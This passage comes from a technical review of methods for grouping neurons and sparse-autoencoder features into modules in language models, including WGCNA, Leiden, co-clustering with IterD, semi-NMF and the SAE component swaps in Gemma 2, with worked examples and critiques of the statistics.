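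Researchers can regress known properties such as length out of each unit's values before correlating them. They can also remove a factor that all units share. In the small model that Wang and colleagues studied, a single direction explained 95% of the variance in their measurements at the end of training, and all the attention heads moved together along it. A factor that strong makes nearly all units correlate with each other. But corrections can also remove real differences between subtypes. For example, if contracts are longer than stories, regressing out length removes part of what distinguishes them.

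Working within one category also leaves fewer inputs, and correlations from small samples are imprecise. With $n$ inputs, the error in a correlation near zero is about $1/\sqrt{n}$, or 0.03 for 1,000 texts. One layer of Llama-3.1-8B has about 103 million pairs of neurons, so even if all the pairs were unrelated, the largest correlation across 1,000 texts would reach about 0.18 by chance, which is close to 0.2. With 10,000 texts, the largest would be about 0.06.

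### Weighted networks

The simplest way to turn correlations into a network is to connect two units whenever their correlation exceeds a cut-off. A cut-off of 0.5 connects a pair correlated at 0.51 but treats a pair at 0.49 the same as a pair at zero. Zhang and Horvath (2005), in *A General Framework for Weighted Gene Co-Expression Network Analysis*, showed that such a cut-off can also create spurious patterns, such as making the neighbours of well-connected genes look less connected to one another than the neighbours of other genes.

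Weighted correlation network analysis (WGCNA) keeps every connection and raises the correlation to a power instead. The strength of the connection between units $i$ and $j$, called the adjacency, is

$$a_{ij} = |r_{ij}|^{b}$$

With $b=6$, a correlation of 0.8 gives an adjacency of 0.26 and a correlation of 0.4 gives 0.004. Halving the correlation divides the adjacency by 64, so strong correlations dominate the network without a sharp cutoff.

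Users normally choose $b$ by looking for a network that is approximately scale-free, meaning that most nodes have few strong connections and a few have very many. UC Davis Bioinformatics Training recommends a power at which the fit to this pattern reaches an $R^2$ of 0.8 to 0.9 while the average node stays reasonably well connected. According to the package FAQ, if no reasonable power achieves this, some samples probably differ from the rest, which produces high correlations among large groups of genes. For a researcher studying a category of texts, failure to find a suitable power would be a useful warning that the category is mixed.

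The scale-free pattern is an expectation about gene networks, and neurons need not follow it. The usual powers may also be too high for finding subtypes. At $b=6$, a correlation of 0.2 becomes 0.00006, so a few accidental correlations of 0.4 would outweigh it. It makes sense to try several powers, including $b=1$, and check whether the modules stay the same.

### Positive and negative correlations

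Because the adjacency formula uses the absolute value of the correlation, two units that always move in opposite directions count as closely connected. A network built this way is called unsigned. In the two-subtype example, correlations of +0.2 and −0.2 give the same adjacency, so the A and B units form a single module.

A signed network maps the correlation to a number between 0 and 1 before raising it to the power:

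$$a_{ij} = \left(\frac{1+r_{ij}}{2}\right)^{b}$$

Strongly negative pairs are now almost unconnected. The scale has changed, so signed networks need about twice the power for a similar effect on strong positive correlations:

| Correlation | Unsigned, $b=6$ | Signed, $b=12$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.26 | 0.28 |
| 0.4 | 0.004 | 0.014 |
| 0.2 | 0.00006 | 0.002 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.0002 |
| −0.2 | 0.00006 | 0.00002 |
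| −0.8 | 0.26 | almost 0 |

In the signed column, connections within a group are about 130 times as strong as those between groups. WGCNA also offers a "signed hybrid" formula, which uses $r^b$ for positive correlations and zero for negative ones. Langfelder, who co-wrote the software, recommends signed networks over unsigned ones.

Some negatively correlated units share a role. One neuron might rise on past-tense verbs while another falls, and both could contribute to the choice of tense. An unsigned network would keep them together. For subtypes, a signed network is the better default because it separates units that respond to opposite subtypes. Taking absolute values of the activations themselves causes a related problem. When Yu and colleagues average the absolute standardised activation, a neuron far below its usual level looks the same as one far above it.

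### Topological overlap

A single correlation can be wrong by chance, so WGCNA also looks at the neighbours that two units share. The topological overlap of units $i$ and $j$ is

$$t_{ij} = \frac{\sum_{u} a_{iu}a_{uj} + a_{ij}}{\min(k_i, k_j) + 1 - a_{ij}}$$

where $u$ runs over all other units and $k_i$ is the sum of all of unit $i$'s connections. The numerator adds the direct connection to the connections through shared neighbours. The denominator adjusts for how well connected the two units are, so that a pair does not score highly just because both units are connected to everything.

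Take the signed hybrid network for the two-subtype example with $b=1$, so that units of the same group have a connection of 0.2 and units of different groups have none. Suppose noise has reduced the connection between two particular A units to 0.05. They still share the other eight A units as neighbours, and the overlap is

$$\frac{8\times 0.2^2 + 0.05}{1.65 + 1 - 0.05} \approx 0.14$$

Now suppose noise has instead created a false connection of 0.2 between an A unit and a B unit. They share no neighbours, and their overlap is $0.2/2.8 \approx 0.07$. The false pair looks four times as close as the true pair by direct correlation, but the true pair is twice as close by topological overlap. *Gene network interconnectedness and the generalized topological overlap measure* calls this effect a filter against spurious or missing connections.

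The filter works only against errors that affect pairs independently. If the texts vary in length, all the units that track length will share neighbours, so their topological overlap will be high.

### From a tree to module scores

WGCNA usually finds modules by hierarchical clustering, with $1-t_{ij}$ as the distance between two units. Each unit starts as its own group, and the algorithm repeatedly joins the two closest groups until all units form a single tree. Units with high overlap join near the tips, and different modules join only near the root. Cutting the tree at some height separates it into branches, and each branch that is large enough becomes a module.

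The cut height determines the number of modules, and Langfelder and Horvath call the best way to choose it an open question. Their software can cut every branch at the same height or adapt the cut to each branch's shape. Li and colleagues choose the height that gives modules the highest average density, which is the average connection strength between members. None of these methods guarantees meaningful groups, and Langfelder and Horvath recommend checking whether modules stay stable when the analysis changes.

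The next step is to compute the module scores. WGCNA uses the eigengene, the first principal component of the members' standardised values, which gives more weight to the units that best follow the common pattern. When all members correlate equally, as the A units do, the weights are equal and the eigengene matches the ordinary mean up to scale. The sign of a principal component is arbitrary, so the researcher should flip it if the score falls when the members rise. The researcher should score new inputs with the original means, standard deviations and weights, because recalculating them would change the score's meaning.

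Langfelder and Horvath's analysis of mouse liver tissue shows how researchers use the score. They grouped 3,600 genes into 18 modules without using any information about the animals, then correlated each module's eigengene with body weight. The strongest correlation was 0.59, for a module of 409 genes. Correlating 18 eigengenes with a trait also requires far fewer tests than correlating 3,600 genes.

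The eigengene and the mean can differ greatly when a module mixes units that move in opposite directions. If an unsigned network merges the A and B units, their mean cancels the difference between the subtypes, as the category probe's score did, but the eigengene is the A-minus-B contrast, so it still separates the subtypes. A researcher can therefore still find a subtype in a merged module by using the eigengene and checking the signs of the weights.

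A unit's correlation with a module's eigengene also measures how strongly the unit belongs to the module. In the example, each A unit has a membership of 0.53 in the A module, and each B unit has −0.38. Small modules inflate these values because each member contributes to the eigengene it is compared with. Ten unrelated units would each correlate at about 0.32 with their mean.

### Correcting for common units

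Binary data need a different measure of similarity. Counting how often two units are active together favours common units, which meet often by chance. A z-score compares the count with what chance would produce. If units $i$ and $j$ are active on $n_i$ and $n_j$ of $N$ prompts, independence predicts $E = n_i n_j/N$ joint activations. If they are actually active together on $n_{ij}$ prompts, then

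$$z = \frac{n_{ij} - E}{\sqrt{E\,(1-n_i/N)(1-n_j/N)}}$$

Suppose two units are each active on 1,000 of a million prompts and are active together on 12. Only one joint activation is expected by chance, so $z$ is about 11. Two other units are each active on 100,000 prompts and are active together on 10,200. The expected count is 10,000 with a standard deviation of 90, so $z$ is only about 2.2. A graph of raw counts would give the common pair a connection 850 times as strong, although the rare pair is active together twelve times as often as expected.

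Very rare units cause the opposite problem. If two units are each active on only 10 prompts and happen to be active together once, $z$ is about 100. Shilov and colleagues therefore required a joint count of at least 5 as well as a z-score of at least 8. They also removed 17 "always on" neurons that each ranked among the most important, by attribution, on more than 20% of prompts.

For units recorded as 0 or 1, the Pearson correlation equals $z/\sqrt{N}$, so the pair with a z-score of 11 has a correlation of just 0.011. Even a tiny correlation has a high z-score on a large enough dataset, so a threshold chosen for one million prompts will let in weaker connections on ten million. The z-score of the common pair in the example would rise from 2.2 to 7 if the same rates held in ten times as many prompts.

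Z-scores also need to be calculated within the category. Suppose 100,000 of the million prompts belong to the category, and two units are each active on 10,000 of them and nowhere else. Suppose also that both are active on 1,000 prompts, the overlap expected if they are independent within the category. Then $z$ is zero when calculated within the category, but about 91 when calculated over all million prompts, where the expected overlap is only 100.

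### Modularity and its resolution limit

Once the graph exists, a community-detection algorithm can divide it without building a tree. Such an algorithm needs a number that rates each possible division, and the best-known one is modularity. For each group it takes the share of the network's connections that lie inside the group and subtracts the share expected if connections were random but every node kept its number of connections:

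$$Q = \sum_s \left[\frac{l_s}{L} - \left(\frac{d_s}{2L}\right)^2\right]$$

$L$ is the total number of connections, $l_s$ is the number inside group $s$, and $d_s$ is the sum of its members' connections.

Whether two groups should merge depends on the size of the whole network, because $L$ appears in the formula. Fortunato and Barthélemy demonstrated this in *Resolution limit in community detection* with 30 cliques, groups in which every node is connected to every other. Each clique has five nodes, and single connections join the cliques in a ring. The obvious division into 30 groups has a modularity of 0.876, but merging neighbouring cliques into 15 pairs raises it to 0.888. In a ring of only 20 of the same cliques, keeping them separate would score higher.

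Maximizing modularity can merge groups with fewer than about $\sqrt{L/2}$ internal connections, where $L$ is the number of connections in the whole graph, even if only a single connection joins the groups. In a neuron graph with a million connections, that limit is about 707. A module of six neurons has at most 15 internal connections, so maximizing modularity could easily merge it into a larger group.

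### The Constant Potts Model

Traag, Van Dooren and Nesterov (2011), in *Narrow scope for resolution-limit-free community detection*, proposed a simpler objective that avoids this dependence, the Constant Potts Model (CPM). It compares each group with a fixed density $\gamma$:

$$H = \sum_c \left[e_c - \gamma\,\frac{n_c(n_c-1)}{2}\right]$$

Here $e_c$ is the total weight of the connections inside group $c$, $n_c is its number of nodes, and the fraction is its number of node pairs. Each pair in a group adds the weight of its connection to $H$ and subtracts $\gamma$. Merging two groups of sizes $n_r$ and $n_s$ therefore improves $H$ only when the average connection weight between them is above $\gamma$. In the ring, neighbouring five-node cliques have one connection among 25 possible pairs, so CPM merges them only if $\gamma$ is below 0.04, however many cliques there are.

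In the two-subtype example, the signed hybrid network with $b=1$ has connections of 0.2 within each group and zero between them. Any $\gamma$ between 0 and 0.2 gives the correct two groups. In the unsigned network, every pair has a connection of 0.2, so no value of $\gamma$ can separate the groups. Below 0.2, the best partition puts all twenty units in one group, and above 0.2, it puts each unit in its own group.

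CPM requires the user to choose $\gamma$. The parameter has the same units as the connections, so suitable values depend on the graph. Shilov and colleagues used values from 32 to 1,024, which are too large for correlations but suit a graph of z-scores. By the formula above, with ten million prompts, a z-score of 32 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.01, and 1,024 to about 0.32.

One value of $\gamma$ is unlikely to suit every module. Kumpula, Saramäki and colleagues, in *Limited resolution in complex network community detection with Potts model approach*, concluded that a single global criterion does not seem able to find all communities when their sizes vary widely. They studied an earlier relative of CPM, but CPM also applies one density threshold to the whole network. When Shilov and colleagues tried 14 values, the best single one covered 5.74% of prompts, the best six together covered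 10.28%, and all 14 covered 10.37%. Pooling results across values can include the same module several times with slightly different members, so the total number of modules means little until the researcher removes near-duplicates. Researchers studying subtypes can also use several values to see whether a broad group splits into smaller ones as $\gamma$ rises.

### The Leiden algorithm

A network can be divided in far too many ways to check them all, so researchers need an algorithm that finds a good division. For years the usual choice was the Louvain algorithm. It starts with each node in its own group and moves one node at a time to the neighbouring group where it most improves the objective. When no move helps, it collapses each group into a single node and repeats the process on the smaller network.

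Traag, Waltman and van Eck (2018), in *From Louvain to Leiden*, found a serious flaw in the Louvain algorithm. Suppose a community contains two trios of nodes connected only through a seventh node. If the seventh node moves to another community, the trios are no longer connected, but moving any one of the remaining nodes may not improve the score that Louvain optimizes. Louvain then merges all six into one node and can no longer separate them. In their experiments, up to 25% of Louvain's communities were badly connected and up to 16% were disconnected. In a neuron graph, this flaw could cause two unrelated sets of neurons to be treated as one module.

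Their replacement, the Leiden algorithm, adds a step before it collapses groups into single nodes. It rebuilds each group from individual nodes, merging only those that are well connected to the rest of the group. A group that has lost the node connecting its parts can therefore split. Leiden guarantees that every community is connected and that, after enough repetitions, moving any subset of a community elsewhere would not improve the objective. The rebuilding step chooses among possible merges partly at random, so two runs can give different modules.

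Leiden's guarantees concern only how well the division fits the graph, so they apply equally to a graph of length-related correlations.

### Units that belong in more than one module

Leiden, like ordinary hierarchical clustering, puts each unit in at most one module. This is often unrealistic because many neurons are polysemantic. Shilov and colleagues note that the restriction can separate neurons that work together, or assign a shared neuron to only one of the groups it belongs to.

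Suppose a category has three equally common subtypes, A, B and C, each with its own units, and one more unit that rises by 1 on both A and B inputs. This shared unit has a correlation of 0.09 with both the A units and the B units. At a low $\gamma$, it fits equally well in either module, and noise determines which one it joins. At a higher $\gamma$, it fits in neither. The list of modules doesn't show that A and B share a unit in either case.

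Graded membership recovers some of this information. After finding the modules, the researcher can correlate every unit with every eigengene, and the shared unit will have similar correlations with A and B. Pooling several resolutions also allows some overlap, since a unit can belong to different groups at different resolutions. Both remedies depend on modules from an algorithm that assumed no overlap, so if many units are shared, the modules may be wrong.

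## Grouping neurons and inputs at the same time

WGCNA and Leiden group the units, and the researcher then works out which inputs activate each module. Co-clustering, also called biclustering, groups the rows and columns of the activation matrix at the same time, so each module is a set of neurons paired with the texts on which they are most active. In the table of stories and legal texts, it could pair units B and C with the stories and units D and E with the legal texts. This appeals to researchers looking for subtypes because a single analysis yields both candidate subtypes and the neurons that may distinguish them.

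### Spectral co-clustering

The idea comes from document analysis. Dhillon (2001), in *Co-clustering documents and words using Bipartite Spectral Graph Partitioning*, observed that a grouping of documents implies a grouping of words, since each word can join the documents it is most associated with, and that a grouping of words likewise implies one of documents. Simply alternating between the two groupings typically produces groups of very unequal size. In the extreme case, everything ends up in one group, which cuts no connections.

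Dhillon therefore treats the matrix as a graph that connects words to documents, and looks for a division with a small normalised cut. For two groups, this is

$$\frac{\text{cut}}{w_1} + \frac{\text{cut}}{w_2}$$

where "cut" is the total weight of the connections between the groups and $w_1$ and $w_2$ are the total connection weights of each group's members. A tiny group has a small $w$, which makes its term large. Finding the best division exactly is computationally intractable for large graphs, so spectral co-clustering approximates it with singular vectors, which describe the main patterns that rows and columns share.

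Suppose four neurons and four prompts form two 2-by-2 blocks with activations of 1, and all other activations are 0.2. The method divides each entry by the square root of the product of its row and column sums, which here is always 2.4. The first pair of singular vectors gives every neuron and prompt the same value, so it cannot separate the blocks. The second pair gives +0.5 to neurons 1 and 2 and prompts 1 and 2, and −0.5 to the rest. K-means, which divides points into $k$ groups around their averages, recovers both blocks from these eight numbers.

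### Mean activation times balance

Yu and colleagues developed ULCMOD (Unsupervised LLM Cross-layer Module Discovery), a co-clustering method for language models. They applied it to the MLP neurons in all layers of three Qwen2.5 models, with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. The prompts came from Infinity-Instruct, a collection of instructions for language models, with 1,200 from each of seven categories: coding, mathematics, linguistics, knowledge, translation, ethics and writing. They used 7,000 prompts to find the modules and held back 1,400 for testing.

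They standardised each neuron's average absolute activation across prompts, so a value of 0 means that the neuron is about as active as usual, and 1 means one standard deviation more active. (The formula in the supplement subtracts the standard deviation where the mean belongs, apparently a misprint.)

The researcher chooses the number of modules, $K$, and each neuron and each prompt must belong to exactly one of them. If module $k$ contains the neurons $U_k$ and the prompts $S_k$, the method tries to maximise the product of two quantities:

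$$\xi = \frac{\sum_k \sum_{i\in U_k,\, j\in S_k} A_{ij}}{\sum_k |U_k||S_k|} \qquad\qquad B = \frac{K}{\sum_k \frac{1}{|U_k||S_k|}}$$

The activation modularity $\xi$ is the mean value of all matrix cells inside a module. The balance score $B$ is the harmonic mean of the module sizes, measured in cells. Yu and colleagues added $B$ because maximising $\xi$ alone can produce one very large module and many tiny ones.

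A small matrix, with neurons as rows and prompts as columns, shows how the two quantities interact:

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 1&1&0&0\\ 1&1&0&0\\ 0&0&1&1\\ 0&0&1&1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The correct split has two modules of four cells each, and every cell contains a 1, so $\xi = 1$, $B = 4$, and their product is 4. If the first three neurons are instead grouped with the first three prompts, and the fourth neuron with the fourth prompt, the modules have nine cells and one cell. Six of these ten cells contain a 1, so $\xi = 0.6$. The balance score is $B = 2/(\tfrac{1}{9}+1) = 1.8$, and the product is 1.08. The ordinary average of the module sizes would be 5, higher than the correct split's 4, but the harmonic mean is much lower because one module has only one cell.

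### The IterD algorithm

Yu and colleagues look for a good division with a step-by-step search called IterD (Iterative Decoupling):

1. Start from an initial division, for example one made by k-means.
2. Keep the prompt groups fixed and take the neurons one at a time. For each neuron, calculate the objective for every module it could join and move it immediately to the best one.
3. Keep the new neuron groups fixed and do the same for each prompt.
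4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until a full round changes nothing.

Starting from the bad split above, IterD first moves neuron 1 into the small module. This is a mistake, but it raises the product from 1.08 to 1.5 because the improvement in balance from 1.8 to 3 outweighs the drop in mean activation from 0.6 to 0.5. IterD then moves neuron 3 and prompt 3 there too, which raises the product to 2 and then to 2.25. In the second round, neuron 1 rejoins neuron 2 and the product reaches 4. The third round changes nothing, so the algorithm stops at the correct split.

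IterD does not always find the real modules. Suppose it starts with neurons 1 and 3 paired with prompts 1 and 3, and neurons 2 and 4 paired with prompts 2 and 4. The product is 2. Each neuron is active on one prompt in each group, so moving it leaves the mean activation unchanged and makes the balance worse. The same is true of moving a prompt. IterD therefore stops immediately, with two modules that each mix the two real ones. Because the result depends on the starting division, it makes sense to try several.

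### Comparison with five clustering methods

Yu and colleagues compared IterD with k-means, mini-batch k-means (a faster variant), agglomerative clustering (the tree-building approach that WGCNA uses), spectral clustering and spectral co-clustering. IterD achieved the highest value of the objective in every setting, but it is the only one of the six methods designed to maximise that objective. With 15 modules in the 7B model, it reached 13.8 million, compared with 7.7 million for spectral co-clustering and 2.0 million for k-means. In the same setting, the mean activation inside modules was nearly as high for k-means (0.80) as for IterD (0.87), and most of the gap in the objective between these two methods came from balance.

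The comparison may also be unfair to spectral co-clustering, because Dhillon's method uses positive connection weights and standardised activations are often negative. Yu and colleagues do not explain how they dealt with this.

A test on held-out prompts is more informative. For each prompt, they calculated the mean activation of each module's neurons and trained a classifier to predict the prompt's category from these module scores alone. Guessing would be right about 14% of the time. With logistic regression on the 7B model, the accuracies were:

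| Modules | k-means | Best of the five methods | IterD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.512 | 0.525 | 0.600 |
| 10 | 0.707 | 0.734 | 0.754 |
| 15 | 0.791 | 0.791 | 0.824 |
| 20 | 0.793 | 0.799 | 0.818 |

With 15 modules, IterD's accuracy is 0.033 higher than that of k-means, a difference of 46 of the 1,400 test prompts. Sampling error on each accuracy is about 0.01, so this gap is unlikely to be due to chance, though some other gaps are much smaller. IterD came first in all 24 combinations of model, number of modules and classifier, but these results are not independent because they use the same test prompts.

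The module scores carry information about the categories, and IterD's carry somewhat more than those of the other methods. However, all six methods produce modules, so the comparison does not show that modules do better than single neurons. A classifier given the 15 most informative individual neurons might do as well or better. Yu and colleagues also kept only prompts that fitted exactly one category, which makes the categories easier to tell apart than in ordinary use.

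### From 10 modules to 20

The most interesting result for the study of subtypes is that modules in the 3B model split into narrower ones when the number of modules increased from 10 to 20. Several modules replaced the one for algorithmic programming, including one for code analysis and debugging and another for software and system programming. The writing module split into the creative, formal and professional modules described earlier. Yu and colleagues conclude that the model organises its functions in a hierarchy.

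More modules would have produced splits whether or not such a hierarchy exists. The method must fill all 20 modules, and the balance score discourages small ones. Equal modules would each contain 700 of the 7,000 prompts when $K=10$ and 350 when $K=20$. Each category has about 1,000 prompts, so at $K=20$ even a completely uniform category would have to spread over about three modules. The actual modules seem to have been similar in size, because the balance score fell from 26.5 million to 6.6 million, almost exactly the factor of four that equal modules would give.

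If eight neurons and eight prompts form two uniform 4-by-4 blocks of ones and the researcher asks for four modules, the best solution cuts each block into two 2-by-2 blocks. There are 18 equally good ways to cut each block, all of them arbitrary. An arbitrary cut can be detected because the neurons in one half are just as active on the other half's prompts as on their own. In a real split between creative and formal writing, the creative-writing neurons should be much less active on formal prompts.

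Yu and colleagues published a heat map that could show this, but only for 10 modules in the 7B model. In it, each neuron group activates strongly on its own prompts and weakly on the others. Independent noise would not produce this much contrast. The average of 700 noisy values varies by only about 0.04, so with noise alone, a neuron assigned to the best of ten prompt groups would average about 0.06 there, compared with the 0.70 they measured. Some contrast is guaranteed, though, because IterD chose the groups to maximise it. An equivalent map for the 3B model's 20 modules, calculated on held-out prompts, would be better evidence about the writing split.

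The objective also doesn't help to choose $K$. In the 3B model, its value fell from 20.8 million with 10 modules to 7.3 million with 20, mainly because smaller modules have lower balance scores. *Neuron-level Interpretation of Deep NLP Models* (2021) describes the general dilemma that too few clusters put dissimilar neurons together, while too many separate similar ones.

IterD also has no rule that keeps the narrower modules inside the broader ones. Showing that a writing module really divided would require knowing how many of its neurons went to each of the three new modules. Yu and colleagues show maps of the neurons coloured by module, but don't give these counts.

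### How the modules got their names

Yu and colleagues used a language model to name the modules. They selected the prompts with the highest scores for each module, put the prompts for all the modules into one request, and asked the model what each group had in common. This question presupposes that each group has something in common, and the highest-scoring prompts may be more alike than the module as a whole. A stricter test would check whether each description predicts which new prompts activate the module.

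The supplement gives an example with five groups, some of which are described by the form of their prompts more than by their function. One group consists of "Short, Direct Queries" and another of prompts in languages other than English. The five descriptions seem to match the five modules in a figure of the 3B model, where these two are named "Information Retrieval" and "Non-English". If so, a module that responds to short prompts has a name that suggests a mental skill.

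Most of the information retrieval neurons were in the early layers, while programming neurons peaked at layer 23 of the 3B model and role-playing neurons at layer 26. Yu and colleagues take this to mean that simple functions need only early processing and complex reasoning needs later layers. The early-layer neurons could instead be responding to prompt length. Prompt length also affects the measurements directly, because the opening tokens make up a larger share of the average for a short prompt.

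Even correct names could describe differences in vocabulary that have no special role in the model. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* controls for this in two ways. It reran the same clustering with measures of how similar the prompts were in meaning, including one based on word vectors, instead of neuron overlap between tasks. It also tested, across all 1,035 pairs of tasks, whether sharing a cognitive domain predicted neuron overlap after accounting for prompt similarity. It concluded that prompt similarity did not drive the groups. Yu and colleagues report no such control.

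### What the accuracy test leaves out

The classification test cannot show whether the narrower modules are real subtypes, because it uses labels for whole categories. A story and a business letter both count as "writing", so telling them apart does not improve a classifier's accuracy. Consistent with this, going from 15 modules to 20 changed accuracy by at most 0.006 across the three models and two classifiers.

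Yu and colleagues also compared categories by measuring the average cosine similarity between different prompts' module scores, within and between categories. Linguistics and translation, for example, had a relatively high similarity of 0.168. A low average within a category could also be a rough sign of subtypes. If a category had two equally common subtypes with perpendicular patterns of module scores, its average similarity would be only 0.5, even if all prompts of the same subtype had identical patterns. Noise would also lower the average, so a low average would only be a reason to look further.

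Neither the paper nor its supplement reports an ablation, a null model or a single-neuron baseline. Without these, we don't know whether removing the creative-writing neurons would harm stories more than reports, whether scrambled data would give equally neat modules, or whether one neuron could separate the same prompts. The evidence supports the claim that groups of neurons in these models differ in how active they are on different kinds of prompt. The subtypes are plausible but still need testing on labelled creative, formal and professional texts.

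A researcher interested only in writing could also run the method on writing prompts alone and standardise the neurons' activations within that set, for the same reason that correlations should be computed within the category.

### Neurons that serve several modules

Like Leiden, IterD puts each neuron in only one module. If the stories and legal texts in the table form separate modules, unit A, which is active on both, has to go in one of them. A general writing module can remain alongside the narrower ones only if it has its own prompts. So the disappearance of the general module at $K=20$ does not show that general writing neurons became more specialised or that the model has none.

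Yu and colleagues describe the rule as a simplification that captures each neuron's primary function, and suggest looking for secondary functions afterwards. *Tackling Polysemanticity with Neuron Embeddings* (2024) offers one way to find them. For each text that strongly activates a neuron, it multiplies the vector entering the MLP, element by element, by the neuron's input weights, then clusters the results. If a neuron in the creative-writing module had a separate cluster of business letters, assigning it to creative writing alone would be misleading.

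Some forms of co-clustering avoid the rule. *Biclustering*, a guide to methods in the Python library scikit-learn, describes a "checkerboard" version in which every group of rows has a typical value on every group of columns. Unit A could then form its own group, with high values on both stories and legal texts.

Semi-nonnegative matrix factorisation (semi-NMF) goes further and allows partial membership. It approximates the activation matrix as a product

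$$A \approx ZY, \qquad Y \ge 0$$

Each column of $Z$ is a weighted combination of neurons, and $Y$ records how much of each combination every input uses. A combination for stories could give large weights to neurons A, B and C, and one for legal text could give large weights to A, D and E. A courtroom drama could use both combinations. *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups* (2025) applies this method to MLP activations and uses the layer's output weights to calculate what each combination adds to the residual stream.

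The researcher still has to choose the number of combinations, so semi-NMF can also divide a uniform category if that number is too high. Its combinations play much the same role as the features of a sparse autoencoder. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) reports that the combinations were competitive with these features in small evaluations, but that systematic large-scale comparisons remain limited.

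## Grouping the features of sparse autoencoders

Semi-NMF combines neurons directly, but a researcher who already has a sparse autoencoder (SAE) can group its features instead. Researchers train SAEs to give each concept its own feature, but splitting and absorption spread a concept over several features in the same layer. Most researchers also train a separate SAE for each layer, so a concept that persists in the residual stream has different features at different depths. The standard Gemma Scope set for Gemma 2 2B has 16,384 features in each of 26 layers, about 426,000 in total, with no indication of which ones belong together.

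### Linking features from layer to layer

In *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026) looked for groups of features that represent one concept across the layers of Gemma 2 2B. They used questions that combine a concept with a relation, such as "China" with "capital city". The first task covered the capital, currency and language of ten countries, and the second covered the translation of 11 English words into Spanish, French and German. The third applied five transformations, such as past tense and antonym, to eight verbs. The model answered every question correctly.

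Each prompt gave three worked examples, such as the capitals of Peru, South Korea and Saudi Arabia, followed by an unfinished sentence about China. At each layer, the researchers kept every feature that was among the five most active at any token. They connected a feature in one layer to a feature in the next if the two features' activations across the prompt's tokens had a Pearson correlation above 0.9. Then they deleted features active on more than 1% of tokens in a large corpus, along with any that had no connections left. They called each remaining set of connected features a "component", their word for a module.

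These correlations come from the tokens of a single prompt, whereas WGCNA correlates units across many inputs. If two features are active only on the word "China", their correlation is 1, whatever each one represents. If one of them is also half as active on "Korea", the correlation falls to about 0.89, which is too low to connect them. The method therefore groups features that respond to the same words in nearly the same proportions. It doesn't require choosing the number of groups, but a single connection is enough to merge two groups that Leiden might keep apart.

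### Choosing the components

A prompt yields many components. To find the ones that matter, Deng and colleagues ablated each one and measured how much the model's next-token probabilities changed, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$D = \sum_t p(t)\,\ln\frac{p(t)}{q(t)}$$

Here $p(t)$ is the probability of token $t$ before the ablation and $q(t)$ is its probability afterwards. If the probability of "Beijing" fell from 97% to 1%, that token would add about 4.4 to the sum. For most questions, only a few components had a large effect.

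The components were extracted automatically, but the researchers had to judge which concept each one represented. Neuronpedia, a public database of SAE features, has descriptions written by a language model, but they were often misleading. No component from the prompts about Spain had a description that mentioned Spain, and some components for the word "beautiful" included features described as being about Scotland. For the country questions, the researchers therefore looked at what the model predicted after they ablated each component. With the China component removed, the most likely answers to the question about China's capital were Madrid (39%), Warsaw (10%) and Rome (9.5%). With the capital component removed, the most likely answers were "the" and "China", and the probability of Beijing fell to 6.4%. In the other two tasks, no single component had such a clear effect, so the researchers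 merged several that seemed relevant.

Most components hardly changed from one question to another. For example, the main China components from the capital and currency prompts were identical. Therefore, for countries and translations, the researchers defined a concept's component as the features common to all its prompts. For verbs, they kept a separate component for each question because that worked better.

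### Swapping one concept for another

Deng and colleagues then tried to change the model's answers by swapping components. They used new prompts with different wording and no worked examples. To replace China with Nigeria, they set the China features to zero and raised each Nigeria feature by a fixed share of the highest activation they had recorded for it. When asked for the capital of China, the model then answered "Abuja". Swapping the capital component for the language component made it name China's language, and swapping both components produced "English", an answer about Nigeria's language. The success rates were:

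| Task | Concept swapped | Relation swapped | Both swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country facts | 96% | 93% | 90% |
| Word translation | 75% | 98% | 64% |
| Verb transformation | 48% | 23% | 19% |

Each rate is for the steering strength that worked best, and the researchers don't describe a separate set of trials for choosing it. Swapping countries worked 96% of the time when they raised the features by 10% of their maximum, 87% at 5%, 84% at 15% and 54% at 20%. Choosing the best setting therefore probably inflated the result only slightly, but the method works well only within a narrow range of strengths. A larger model, Gemma 2 9B, gave similar results on the country questions, with rates of 93%, 97% and 92%.

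The verb results are much weaker. Swapping in the relation never worked for synonyms, antonyms or the past tense, though it worked 81% of the time for "first letter". Some verb components may also be mislabelled. When the researchers asked for the past tense of "break" and "hide" and steered towards "sink", the model produced "sought" and "slid". They suggest that the "sink" component may represent words beginning with "s".

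Even a component can miss part of its concept. When the researchers replaced "fish" with other words in the translation task, the model often produced words for the sea, a river or a boat, so some knowledge related to fish had apparently survived the ablation.

Removing country components left accuracy at 100% on other country questions and 93% on translation, so their effects were fairly specific. Removing verb components lowered accuracy to between 63% and 73% on all three tasks.

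### Components compared with single features

Deng and colleagues also compared components with single features, though only on the country questions. For each country and relation, they found the feature whose ablation caused the largest KL divergence and repeated the swaps with that feature alone:

| Swapped | Single feature | Full component |
|---|---|---|
| Country | 83% | 96% |
| Relation | 83% | 93% |
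| Both | 75% | 90% |

They conclude that the model spreads concepts over groups of features. The results support this, since components did better in all three comparisons, but a single feature was enough in most trials. The smallest gap, for relations, is about six of 60 trials, all involving the same three relations.

The comparison also favoured components in two ways. The researchers chose each component partly because removing it changed the answer in the expected direction, whereas they chose the single feature only for the size of its effect. They also describe tuning only for full components, although a single feature may need a stronger push than dozens acting together. The comparison does not show that co-activation is a good way to choose the group, because several individually influential features, chosen without a graph, might have worked equally well.

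The study describes whole concepts more fully but does not look for subtypes. It keeps only the features common to every prompt about a country, which removes the features that appear in only some contexts and are most likely to reveal a subtype. If the model represented China differently in questions about money and questions about geography, the final component would leave out the difference.

### Feature modules in a model of single cells

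In *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic*, Kendiukhov (2026) grouped SAE features in Geneformer, a transformer trained on data from about 30 million single cells. Geneformer reads a cell as a list of genes ranked by how active they are, so genes take the place of words. For each of the model's 18 layers, Kendiukhov trained an SAE with 4,608 features that keeps only the 32 most active at each gene. The data for the graphs came from 2,000 cells of the human leukaemia line K562, which provided about four million gene positions per layer.

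The strength of the link between two features was their pointwise mutual information (PMI):

$$\text{PMI}(i,j) = \log_2 \frac{P(i,j)}{P(i)\,P(j)}$$

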